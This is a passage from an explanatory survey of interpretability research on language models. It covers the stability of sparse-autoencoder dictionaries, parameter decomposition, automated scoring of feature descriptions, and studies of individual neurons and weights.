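Peng and colleagues argue that some structure stays stable despite the instability. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from one large fixed set. Suppose there are M atoms and no input needs more than K of them. If the directions don't overlap too much and the atoms occur in varied enough combinations and strengths, no other exact dictionary can use fewer than K parts per input. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M parts must use at least 2K of them for some inputs.

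Someone who always saw a tree next to a sidewalk could save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would have to say "sidewalktree" and "no sidewalk". The saving disappears once the two occur separately, which favors having a word for each.

Their second result concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let p_i be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and T(m) the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common. A good dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

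p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. If p_i falls in proportion to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to √m. Leaving out the constant, that is only 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 for one of 131,072. The theorem thus predicts that the commonest latents are stable but guarantees very few of them, though simulations recovered a much larger share.

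To test the prediction, Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. For dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions in one model and 69.4% in the other had a match in every larger dictionary. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched when the dictionaries were trained on different texts. At most 15% of the directions found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, matched.

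They also found that broad latents can return after they split. In one of the models, they looked for a latent that responds to inputs beginning with "a". The table shows the share of inputs with each two-letter beginning that activated the broadest such latent:

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
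| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents had replaced the general one for most of "ab", "ap" and "as". With 131,072 latents, the general latent covered these again, alongside the specific ones. But the largest dictionary had 128 active latents per input, compared with 32 for the middle one. When the smaller dictionaries also had 128, the general latent's dip in coverage disappeared. Peng and colleagues therefore suspect that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, a better sparsity setting may prevent much of it.

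These results are easier to reconcile with those of Paulo and Belrose than the percentages suggest. About 70% of 4,096 latents is fewer than 3,000, while 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000. A large dictionary can contain a stable core of common latents and many rare ones that change from run to run, which fits what Gerasimov and colleagues found about rare latents. However, the studies used different kinds of model, and Peng and colleagues recommend testing their predictions on residual streams next. A cosine of 0.7 also allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two directions, which makes them very similar for vectors in thousands of dimensions but far from identical.

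If every autoencoder found the same atoms, that would be evidence about the model's representations, but researchers would still have to show that later layers use the atoms separately.

### The lookup-table argument

Toy models and repeated runs test particular dictionaries. The lookup table of invented parts, mentioned earlier, gives Bushnaq and colleagues a general argument that good reconstruction from a few parts can't establish that the parts are mechanisms:

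1. For each training input x, someone can invent a simple set of weights θ_x that gives the same output on x as the full model.
2. They can declare θ_x important on x and unimportant on every other input. Each input then needs only one part, and the reconstruction is perfect.
3. They can add a filler part, unimportant everywhere, so that the parts add up exactly to the model.
4. For all this they needed only the model's outputs and, for the filler, its total weights.
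5. The dictionary therefore says nothing about how the model computes its answers, and will not work on new inputs.

It follows that perfect reconstruction, extreme sparsity and an exact sum are not enough, even together. The smallest example is a model with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input. Suppose its training inputs are 1, 3 and 5. The false dictionary has three parts with a weight of 2 each, one for each input, and a fourth part of −4 to make the total 2. For the input 3, the right output is 6:

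| Parts kept | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The part for 3 | 2 | 6 |
| All four parts | 2 | 6 |
| The parts for 3 and 5 | 4 | 12 |
| The part for 3 and the fourth part | −2 | −6 |

As with the false split of the identity matrix, the errors appear only when some of the unneeded parts are removed and others are kept, and VPD's masks test such combinations. An accurate dictionary for this model has one part with a weight of 2, which is needed for every input.

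The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose the parts in S₁ explain the model's output on one input and the parts in S₂ explain its output on another. The parts found only in S₂ are not needed on the first input, so adding them should not change the output there. The same is true of the parts found only in S₁ on the second input. The union of S₁ and S₂ then explains the outputs on both inputs, and in principle researchers could keep adding inputs until they had explained the whole model. With the false dictionary, combining just the first two sets gives the wrong output.

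Activation dictionaries can have a similar flaw. Makelov and colleagues note that an autoencoder with about 100,000 latents could assign a separate latent to every combination of the two names and their order. It would represent each prompt almost perfectly with one active latent, but it would not separate the three facts. They guard against this by measuring how much of the activation an edit replaces, since swapping such a latent replaces nearly everything. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues does not rule out this dictionary, because it assumes that atoms vary freely in strength. The facts in this task are either present or absent, so a finite list can cover every case.

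### What the removal requirement leaves open

Researchers can test only some of the possible combinations. Long adversarial searches still break VPD's decomposition, though the false dictionary would fail far more easily. Bushnaq and colleagues are not sure their decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

Complete robustness would be too strict a demand, so they suggest asking which removals researchers are likely to make in practice, and on which inputs. By that standard, a short description that leaves out the tiny effects of minor parts is mostly, but not completely, faithful to the model. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model or predict its behavior, but it makes the right dictionary depend partly on the intended use.

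Two dictionaries could both meet the removal requirement and still divide the model differently. Even a decomposition whose only part is the whole model meets it, since there is nothing to remove. Only the additional requirement that the parts be few and simple excludes that decomposition, and there is no settled measure of simplicity.

Finally, there may be no real mechanisms to find. Bushnaq and colleagues say that parts meeting all their requirements are strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but only if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They assume that a network uses different parts of itself on different inputs, and concede that a network without this property couldn't be split into separate working units. Peng and colleagues' proofs likewise assume that atoms exist.

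These assumptions are partly testable. If a network had no separable parts, a sound decomposition should need nearly all of its subcomponents on every input, as SPD's did for the output matrix with 50 subcomponents. The small language model, by contrast, needs only about 2% of its live subcomponents per token. But those alone predict somewhat worse than the full model, so the separation is approximate. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect subcomponents to range continuously from those that affect the output a great deal to those that hardly affect it, and the number worth keeping to depend on how accurate a description has to be.

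## Recording which inputs activate a component

Even a dictionary that matches the model closely is only a long list of vectors. To find out what each component does, researchers usually begin by recording where it is active. The procedure is much the same for latents and subcomponents:

1. Run the model over a large body of text and compute every component's value at every token.
2. For each component, save some of the passages in which it was active.
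3. Write a short description of what these passages have in common.
4. Test the description on other passages.

Recording each component's activation on every token produces far more values than is practical to store. Cao and colleagues ran 3.28 million tokens through decompositions of single matrices with up to 36,864 components, which gives about 120 billion values for the larger matrices. They worked from 400 examples per component, each 41 tokens long and centred on a token at which the component was active.

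### Two meanings of "active"

For VPD subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues use the two definitions given earlier. One is the subcomponent activation

a_c = ‖u_c‖ (v_c · x)

which measures how strongly the input x lines up with the direction the subcomponent reads. Since some subcomponents seem to do unrelated jobs at positive and negative values, a list of examples sorted by absolute size would mix the two.

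The other is causal importance, g_c. It is the importance network's prediction of how much of the subcomponent must be kept for the output to stay about the same, no matter which unneeded parts are removed.

The two definitions give different results when another part of the model cancels a subcomponent's output. For example, a neuron might receive input from two subcomponents and set negative totals to zero. Subcomponent P takes the dot product of the input with (1, 1) and adds twice the result to the neuron. Subcomponent Q takes the dot product of the input with (0, 1) and subtracts five times the result. Later layers receive only the neuron's final value.

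| Input | P adds | Q adds | Neuron's final value | Importance of P | Importance of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

P is twice as active on (1, 1) as on (1, 0), but on (1, 1) Q outweighs it. As long as at least 80% of Q remains, the neuron stays at zero however much of P is kept. A list of P's examples sorted by activation would therefore start with (1, 1), where P has no effect, while a list based on causal importance would contain only (1, 0). If the importance values are correct, a subcomponent with an activation of exactly zero is never marked as important, because it writes nothing, so removing it changes nothing.

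Causal importance is closer to what researchers want to know, but it is not a pure observation, because the importance network learned its values from ablations. A high value on a passage predicts that removing the subcomponent there will do damage. If researchers remove it and see damage, they have confirmed that prediction but have not added independent evidence. The network's input is also the whole text, including later tokens, and some of the pattern in its values may come from its own processing. Activations don't have this problem, so researchers who want the recording and the ablation to check each other can choose passages by activation and then remove the subcomponent.

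### Writing and scoring descriptions

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of components, too many for people to read examples of each, so researchers show a language model each component's examples with the active tokens highlighted and ask for a short description. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million components of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

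A second model, the judge, then tests the description. In simulation, the judge reads the description and predicts how active the component is at each token of a new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Suppose the description is "animals" and the text is "the dog chased a cat". If the true activations are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 6, and the judge predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, the correlation is 0.98. Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict a number for every token.

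Detection takes less compute because the judge only has to identify which of several passages activate the component. The score depends on the mix of passages. *SAEBench* uses four passages chosen for their activation and ten chosen at random. If none of the random ones activates the component, a judge that always answers "not active" is right 71% of the time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 passages of each kind, so the same judge would score 50%.

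In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the component. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the description captures the general context but misses a pattern in the tokens themselves.

### Finding the intruder

A component may have a clear pattern that its description misses, so it helps to test the examples without any description. In intruder detection, a judge sees several passages that activate the component and one that does not, and has to pick out the odd one. With five passages in total, random guessing is right 20% of the time.

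Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD's scores rose sharply when they ignored causal importances below 0.1. With this filter, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained on the output of each layer, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output. They argue that the filter is fair because removing everything below 0.1 hardly changes the model's loss. That is a good reason to ignore the weak cases when explaining the model's behaviour, but the high scores then apply to only part of each subcomponent's record.

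Cao and colleagues compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, on one matrix from each of three models. The table also includes their single-matrix transcoder. Llama 3.3 70B was the judge, and each score is an average over 200 components.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
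| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

On the Gemma matrix, ASPD scored 0.62, while VPD scored 0.20, which is no better than guessing. The filter helped VPD on GPT-2 but made little difference on the two larger models. Cao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and did not retune VPD's sparsity setting for each model, so the figures are better evidence that ASPD works on these matrices than that VPD can't work on them.

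The way they chose intruders may also have lowered VPD's score, because they took each one from another component's examples. They measured the overlap between two components as the number of distinct tokens that activate both, divided by the number that activate at least one. On the Gemma matrix, the average overlap was 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD. When two components respond to many of the same tokens, an intruder taken from one may well activate the other too, leaving the judge no real intruder to identify. Some of VPD's failure may therefore come from components that duplicate each other rather than components without a pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues used intruders that did not activate the component, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

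### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A good score means that a pattern in the text predicts when a component is active, but not necessarily that the model learned this pattern in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing the weights of Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. In one version, they drew every matrix, including the embeddings, from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. They then trained autoencoders on the residual streams of the random and the trained models, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

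In the largest model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. The difference was clearer in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the control's scores were close to chance.

The control suggests where the patterns in the random networks come from. A random network still gives the word "cat" the same embedding every time. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where z is a list, mostly zeros, of the things present in the text and the columns of D are their directions. A random matrix W turns this into

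Wx = (WD) z

The list z is unchanged and only the directions are new, so an autoencoder can still find a latent for "cat". In toy models, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers may also make the data look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more.

They did find a difference that the scores had missed. Let p_t be the share of a latent's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token t. The entropy

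H = −Σ_t p_t ln p_t

is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 2.08 if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to stay low. A latent for one token is very easy to describe correctly, so fuzzing rewards it as much as a latent for an abstract idea, or more.

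Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. Later papers cite an earlier version of their study as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title makes a narrower claim about the scores, which the evidence supports better.

In a follow-up study, Gerasimov and colleagues also got high detection scores on a random GPT-2, but the latents did not reappear when they trained the autoencoder with another seed. They propose also testing whether latents are stable across seeds. This test would catch the failure, but a latent can be stable and still have no role in the model's computation.

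*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a much clearer difference between random and trained models. It looks for features in the model's own dimensions, without training a dictionary. In untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 features reached the required score of 0.75. In an untrained Mistral 7B, 11 did. A separate search without predefined features found one candidate across the three models, and the tokens that activated it had nothing in common. These results most likely differ from those of Heap and colleagues because a random network preserves information about tokens in directions that an autoencoder can learn to find, but nothing aligns these directions with single dimensions.

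Korznikov and colleagues restricted the autoencoder and left the model unchanged. In one version, for Gemma-2-2B, each latent's writing direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Its detection score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an unrestricted autoencoder. They conclude that such scores can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

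Training could still change the latents in two ways, which makes the result less damaging than it first appears. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a part of length 0.6 at right angles to that direction, and training can point that part anywhere. The reading directions, which determine when a latent is active, were also free to change. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the reading directions instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that the detection score depends on when a latent is active, not on what it writes.

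### What the examples leave out

Researchers often choose the passages on which a component is most active. These are the easiest to describe but may not be typical. If a component is active on 10,000 tokens, the top 20 are 0.2% of them. Suppose the top 20 all come from legal contracts and the rest come from formal writing of every kind. "Legal contracts" will then look like a good description, and a test on other strong examples will confirm it. *SAEBench* reduces the problem by adding passages drawn at random, favoring those with stronger activations. Kim and colleagues divide the activations into four groups by strength and take five passages from each.

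The choice of text also limits what anyone can find. If a component responds to all the months but the corpus consists of harvest reports, most of its examples will mention September or October, and "autumn" will seem a good description. Testing that description on more harvest reports won't reveal the mistake, which appears only on other kinds of text, where an explanation of the model would be most useful.

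A list of examples also cannot show where a component fails to respond. *SAEBench* describes latents for words beginning with "S" that respond to perhaps 95% of such words, because narrower latents respond to the rest instead. One of the experts who worked with Kim and colleagues found a similar pair in Gemma-2-9B. The first latent responded to words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own latent. Each description seemed right until the expert compared the two latents. Anyone who used the first latent to detect "sta" words would miss a common one without warning.

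Some activation patterns depend on a token's position in the text rather than on the words. In the second attention layer of their small model, Bushnaq and colleagues found two query subcomponents that tend to be active just after the first token of a text. The automated labels for these subcomponents seem to have missed this. Three key subcomponents are important almost only in the first few tokens. Such patterns are hard to detect from a short passage with highlighted words, especially if the model writing the description isn't told where in the text the passage begins.

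Examples are even less helpful for a component that is nearly always active. In the same layer, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%, so their examples look like ordinary text. Bushnaq and colleagues instead examined the weights and found that the pair's contribution to the attention score is strongest when the query and key positions are close together, which suggests that it directs attention to recent tokens.

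### How often automated descriptions fail

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help people find faulty descriptions and to determine whether the description or the latent is to blame. They tried it on 16,384 latents from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models had described each latent, and three scores were available for each description. Three experts then sorted the latents into five categories:

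- The descriptions are accurate.
- The descriptions miss a pattern in spelling or word form.
- The descriptions miss a pattern in topic or tone.
- Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily.
- The examples have no coherent pattern.

Each expert gave a final category to between 85 and 106 latents by hand, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest. By this count, 45% to 51% of the latents had accurate descriptions, and 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern. A better describing model would not help with the second group, because the problem is in the latents themselves.

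These percentages are rough. One of the researchers, with help from a language model, prepared reference labels for the 233 latents that at least one expert had categorised by hand. Agreement with the reference labels was measured by macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight and is 1 when agreement is perfect. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. The classifier's labels, which make up nearly all of the total, scored 0.23 to 0.29.

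The reference labels are more useful for judging the automated scores. Kim and colleagues tested a simple rule that used the scores and a few other statistics, but no human judgement. It classified 58% of the latents without a coherent pattern as well explained, and correctly identified only 10% of them. The rule accepted any latent with an average score of at least 0.35, which is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so a stricter cut-off would presumably have accepted fewer of these latents. The experts made little use of the scores.

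### What a component reads and what it writes

All these tests concern the inputs that activate a component. A rank-one subcomponent makes it clear what they leave out. The two subcomponents

u vᵀ and −u vᵀ

have the same activation on every input, and therefore the same examples and the same description. Yet one of them adds exactly what the other takes away. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the direction each one writes.

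Cao and colleagues followed one such path through the seventh MLP layer of GPT-2 small, counting from zero. A component in the first matrix is active on text about NBC, ABC and Fox. It interacts strongly with a component in the second matrix that is active on news text more generally. The second component writes to latents for news, papers and tabloids. A label such as "American broadcasters" would describe what activates the first component but not the step from particular companies to news in general.

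They also tested on a larger scale whether components write what their inputs suggest. For each matrix they trained a separate autoencoder on its output. They then looked for the latent j that component c affects most, using the estimate

effect = (average of |g_c (v_c · x)| over tokens where j is active) × (e_j · u_c)

where e_j is the direction that latent j reads. A judge compared nine examples that activated the component with nine that activated the latent, and gave 3 points if they seemed similar in meaning, 2 if it was unsure and 1 if they seemed different. Cao and colleagues subtracted the average for random pairs, so 0 means no better than chance and the highest possible result is 2.

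| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| VPD | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

ASPD does better than VPD here too. On the Gemma matrix, however, its result is only 0.30, compared with an intruder score of 0.62, so coherent inputs did not guarantee an equally clear match on the output side. Its advantage over the single-matrix transcoder also almost disappears there.

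The test has two weaknesses. The estimate ignores the sign of v_c · x, so if a component's dot products are mostly negative, the test can pair it with a latent that it suppresses. The judge can also give a low score to a component that works correctly. For example, a component that reads an opening bracket and helps to predict a closing one should write something different from what it reads, and the judge would score it lower for that difference.

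Conversely, a component can have a clear effect but no obvious pattern in its inputs. For example, a latent might raise the probability of the word "the" after many unrelated phrases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that latents best described by their outputs may need their own category. In their study, an expert who saw only the activating passages could easily have classified such a latent as having no coherent pattern.

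## Studying neurons and single weights without a learned dictionary

An extracted dictionary depends on the random seed, the sparsity setting and the training text as well as on the model. Neurons and weights don't have this problem because they are already part of the model. In 2026 several research groups argued that the field had given up on studying them too soon.

### The argument against superposition

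In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued as a working hypothesis that the features in most neurons are related and that researchers had missed the relation. If superposition explains polysemantic neurons, by contrast, someone who knows one of a neuron's features can infer almost nothing about the others.

Much of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now believes this neuron responds to a V shape common to both. In another famous case, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, although researchers had assumed the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover.

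Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and judged 99% to 100% of the new model's last-layer neurons easily interpretable. Versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 provided a more direct test of superposition, which predicts that smaller networks have more neurons that mix unrelated things. Instead, the smaller networks' neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for particular kinds of car.

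Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models develop by "recursive generalization". For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

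These figures depend on the audit's cutoff for ignoring weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting by pole is generous too, because a neuron with unrelated functions at its two poles counts as two clean ones. A shared history also doesn't make a neuron predictable. Someone who knew only that a neuron responds to "iy" would not guess that it also responds to "do it yourself".

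The news report also cites sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Labels for single neurons wouldn't answer Hilton's objection, because they don't explain how the neurons work together.

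Refuting superposition would also not show that neurons are the right units. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). There are as many neurons as features, but the first neuron responds to both features, and a researcher would have to rotate the directions to separate the features.

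Linsefors draws different evidence from VPD, which kept fewer MLP subcomponents alive than the small model has MLP neurons. The model has 12,288 of these neurons, and only 9,972 subcomponents survived across all its matrices, including attention. If the MLP layers contained many more mechanisms than neurons, the count would probably be higher, although VPD's penalty on importance may also have kept it low.

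### How many neurons a token needs

In November 2026 Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. In each layer they kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

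A rise of 2.9% is about 0.06 for a model with a loss of 2, and even a small rise can mean that a model has lost much of what it learned late in training. The result also comes from one model, and the experiment did not touch the shared expert, which processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that counting this expert raises the proportion of active neurons kept from 8% to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit.

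The same post measures 23 open models, allowing each a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. These are the figures for the four families of dense models, which have no experts:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
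| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a clear and accurate label, a full explanation of one prediction would still be far too long to read.

Neurons in experts may also look more selective than they are because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This explanation may not apply to the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

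testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a broader objection to both Goodfire studies. Results like these depend on the prompts that researchers test, while a major purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in situations nobody expected. A 2.9% rise in average loss on ordinary text says little about whether weak activations matter in a rare and dangerous case.

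### Grouping activations by cause and effect

A neuron can take part in the same computation on texts that look unrelated, so Tigges and colleagues trace its subcircuits, the earlier neurons that drive its activation and the later neurons that use its output. They cluster these subcircuits into modes, the neuron's different computational roles. Most neurons have a single mode, or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest have a few. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

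Tigges and colleagues include a set of random directions as baselines because a clustering method could find a few distinct modes in almost any data. Each random direction mixes many neurons. If its activations fell into equally few modes, the result would come from the method rather than the neurons.

They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom resembles what activates a neuron. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and put back activations that the judge had simulated from the description. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage they considered repairable. This test measures whether a description captures enough to preserve the model's behavior, which a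 correlation between predicted and true activations doesn't. Using the descriptions, the agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

### A neuron that writes "John"

Researchers can also judge a neuron by what it writes. In Llama, Qwen and similar models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second number:

a = SiLU(g · x) (r · x)

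where g and r are two reading directions and SiLU is a smooth curve that nearly closes the gate when g · x is strongly negative. If g · x is 3 and r · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If g · x is −3 instead, it is only about 0.3. The neuron adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so it can write w or −w in varying amounts, but nothing else.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret w with the Jacobian lens in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens measures how later values respond to small changes in the residual stream, averaged over many token positions. This gives one matrix per layer, which researchers can use to translate a vector into tokens. Some positions add noise to the average, and a newer version of the lens reduces this noise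 by treating clusters of activations separately.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it writes −w. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. A researcher who looked only at the inputs could reasonably call the neuron polysemantic, even though its output is easy to describe.

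Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is strong evidence that neurons don't write arbitrary mixtures of concepts. It is weaker evidence that researchers can predict when a neuron will be active, because the "John" neuron passes the test even though the contexts that activate it have little in common except the name.

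They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. When they studied how models recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so knowledge can still be readable when it is spread over many neurons.

### Neurons that work in groups

If a model spreads its computations over many neurons, researchers need a way to find the neurons that work together. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without first choosing which behaviors to study. They used gradients to estimate which neurons most influenced the last prediction in each of ten million prompts, and linked neurons that were influential on the same prompts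 more often than chance would explain. They then clustered the linked neurons into groups of at most 128 and tested the groups on new prompts.

One group has six neurons in six layers and favors words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing the group on prompts that end in "an" gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six neurons and four others that are active on most text, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. On this task, the ten neurons can therefore replace the full MLPs of those six layers, but they don't make the whole prediction, because the other layers and all the attention heads stayed intact.

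The six neurons are also largely redundant. When only these six and the four common neurons were running in those layers, removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing two particular neurons from the six raised it to 0.65, and also removing a third raised it to 2.20. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

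Other groups add numbers, close parentheses or copy a file name from earlier in the text. On 10.3% of new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group that was both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that met both criteria across at least twelve layers. The true rates could be higher, because the method examines only the last token position and the clustering can miss groups. Still, the groups found leave most of the model's predictions unexplained.

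### Testing a single weight

In an ordinary model, it is nearly hopeless to work out what each of a neuron's thousands of incoming weights does, because one weight hardly affects anything by itself. This is more practical in weight-sparse transformers, where training forces most weights to zero.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, remove a part of the model first and then record the effects, which reverses the usual order. They set one MLP weight to zero, run the model over text and find the positions where its predictions change most. They then give these passages to a language model, which proposes rules for when the weight matters as short Python functions. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

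To test a rule f, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule holds and measure the cross-entropy loss, CE_f. They compare it with the loss of the intact model, CE₀, and the loss with the weight removed everywhere, CE_∅:

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

They then keep the weight only where the rule does not hold, and call the result the inverse. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.000, and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If keeping the weight only where the rule holds gives 2.002, the recovery is 0.8. If keeping it everywhere else gives 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, here 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule also fails if it holds at more than half of all positions, because a rule that always holds would score 1 without explaining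 anything about the weight.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passes only if its average score over ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
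| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between 9.6% and 1.5% is the best evidence that sparsity itself helps. Part of the gap may be due to the sparse models having more weights with a measurable effect on the loss. About a quarter of those weights passed, whereas many weights in dense models have effects too small to distinguish from noise.

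Examining single weights can also correct a description of a neuron. One neuron in the code model seemed simply to detect digits. It had nine nonzero input weights, and several of them had their own rules, such as rules for one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

Even in the code model, 85% of nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most of a sparse model's parameters have explanations, but that is mainly because 98% to 99% of them are zero. The pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and nearly all of them concern a few neighboring tokens. A weight that depends on whether a passage is about a person would fail because the rules can't express that condition.

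Researchers also don't know how much a specially trained model can reveal about an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, who introduced the sparse code model in 2025, found that sparser weights make a model less capable, though this trade-off is less severe in larger models. Jacob Drori, who trained the story models, found that small, readable circuits in sparse models can misrepresent the model's own computation.

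### Large weights that do nothing useful

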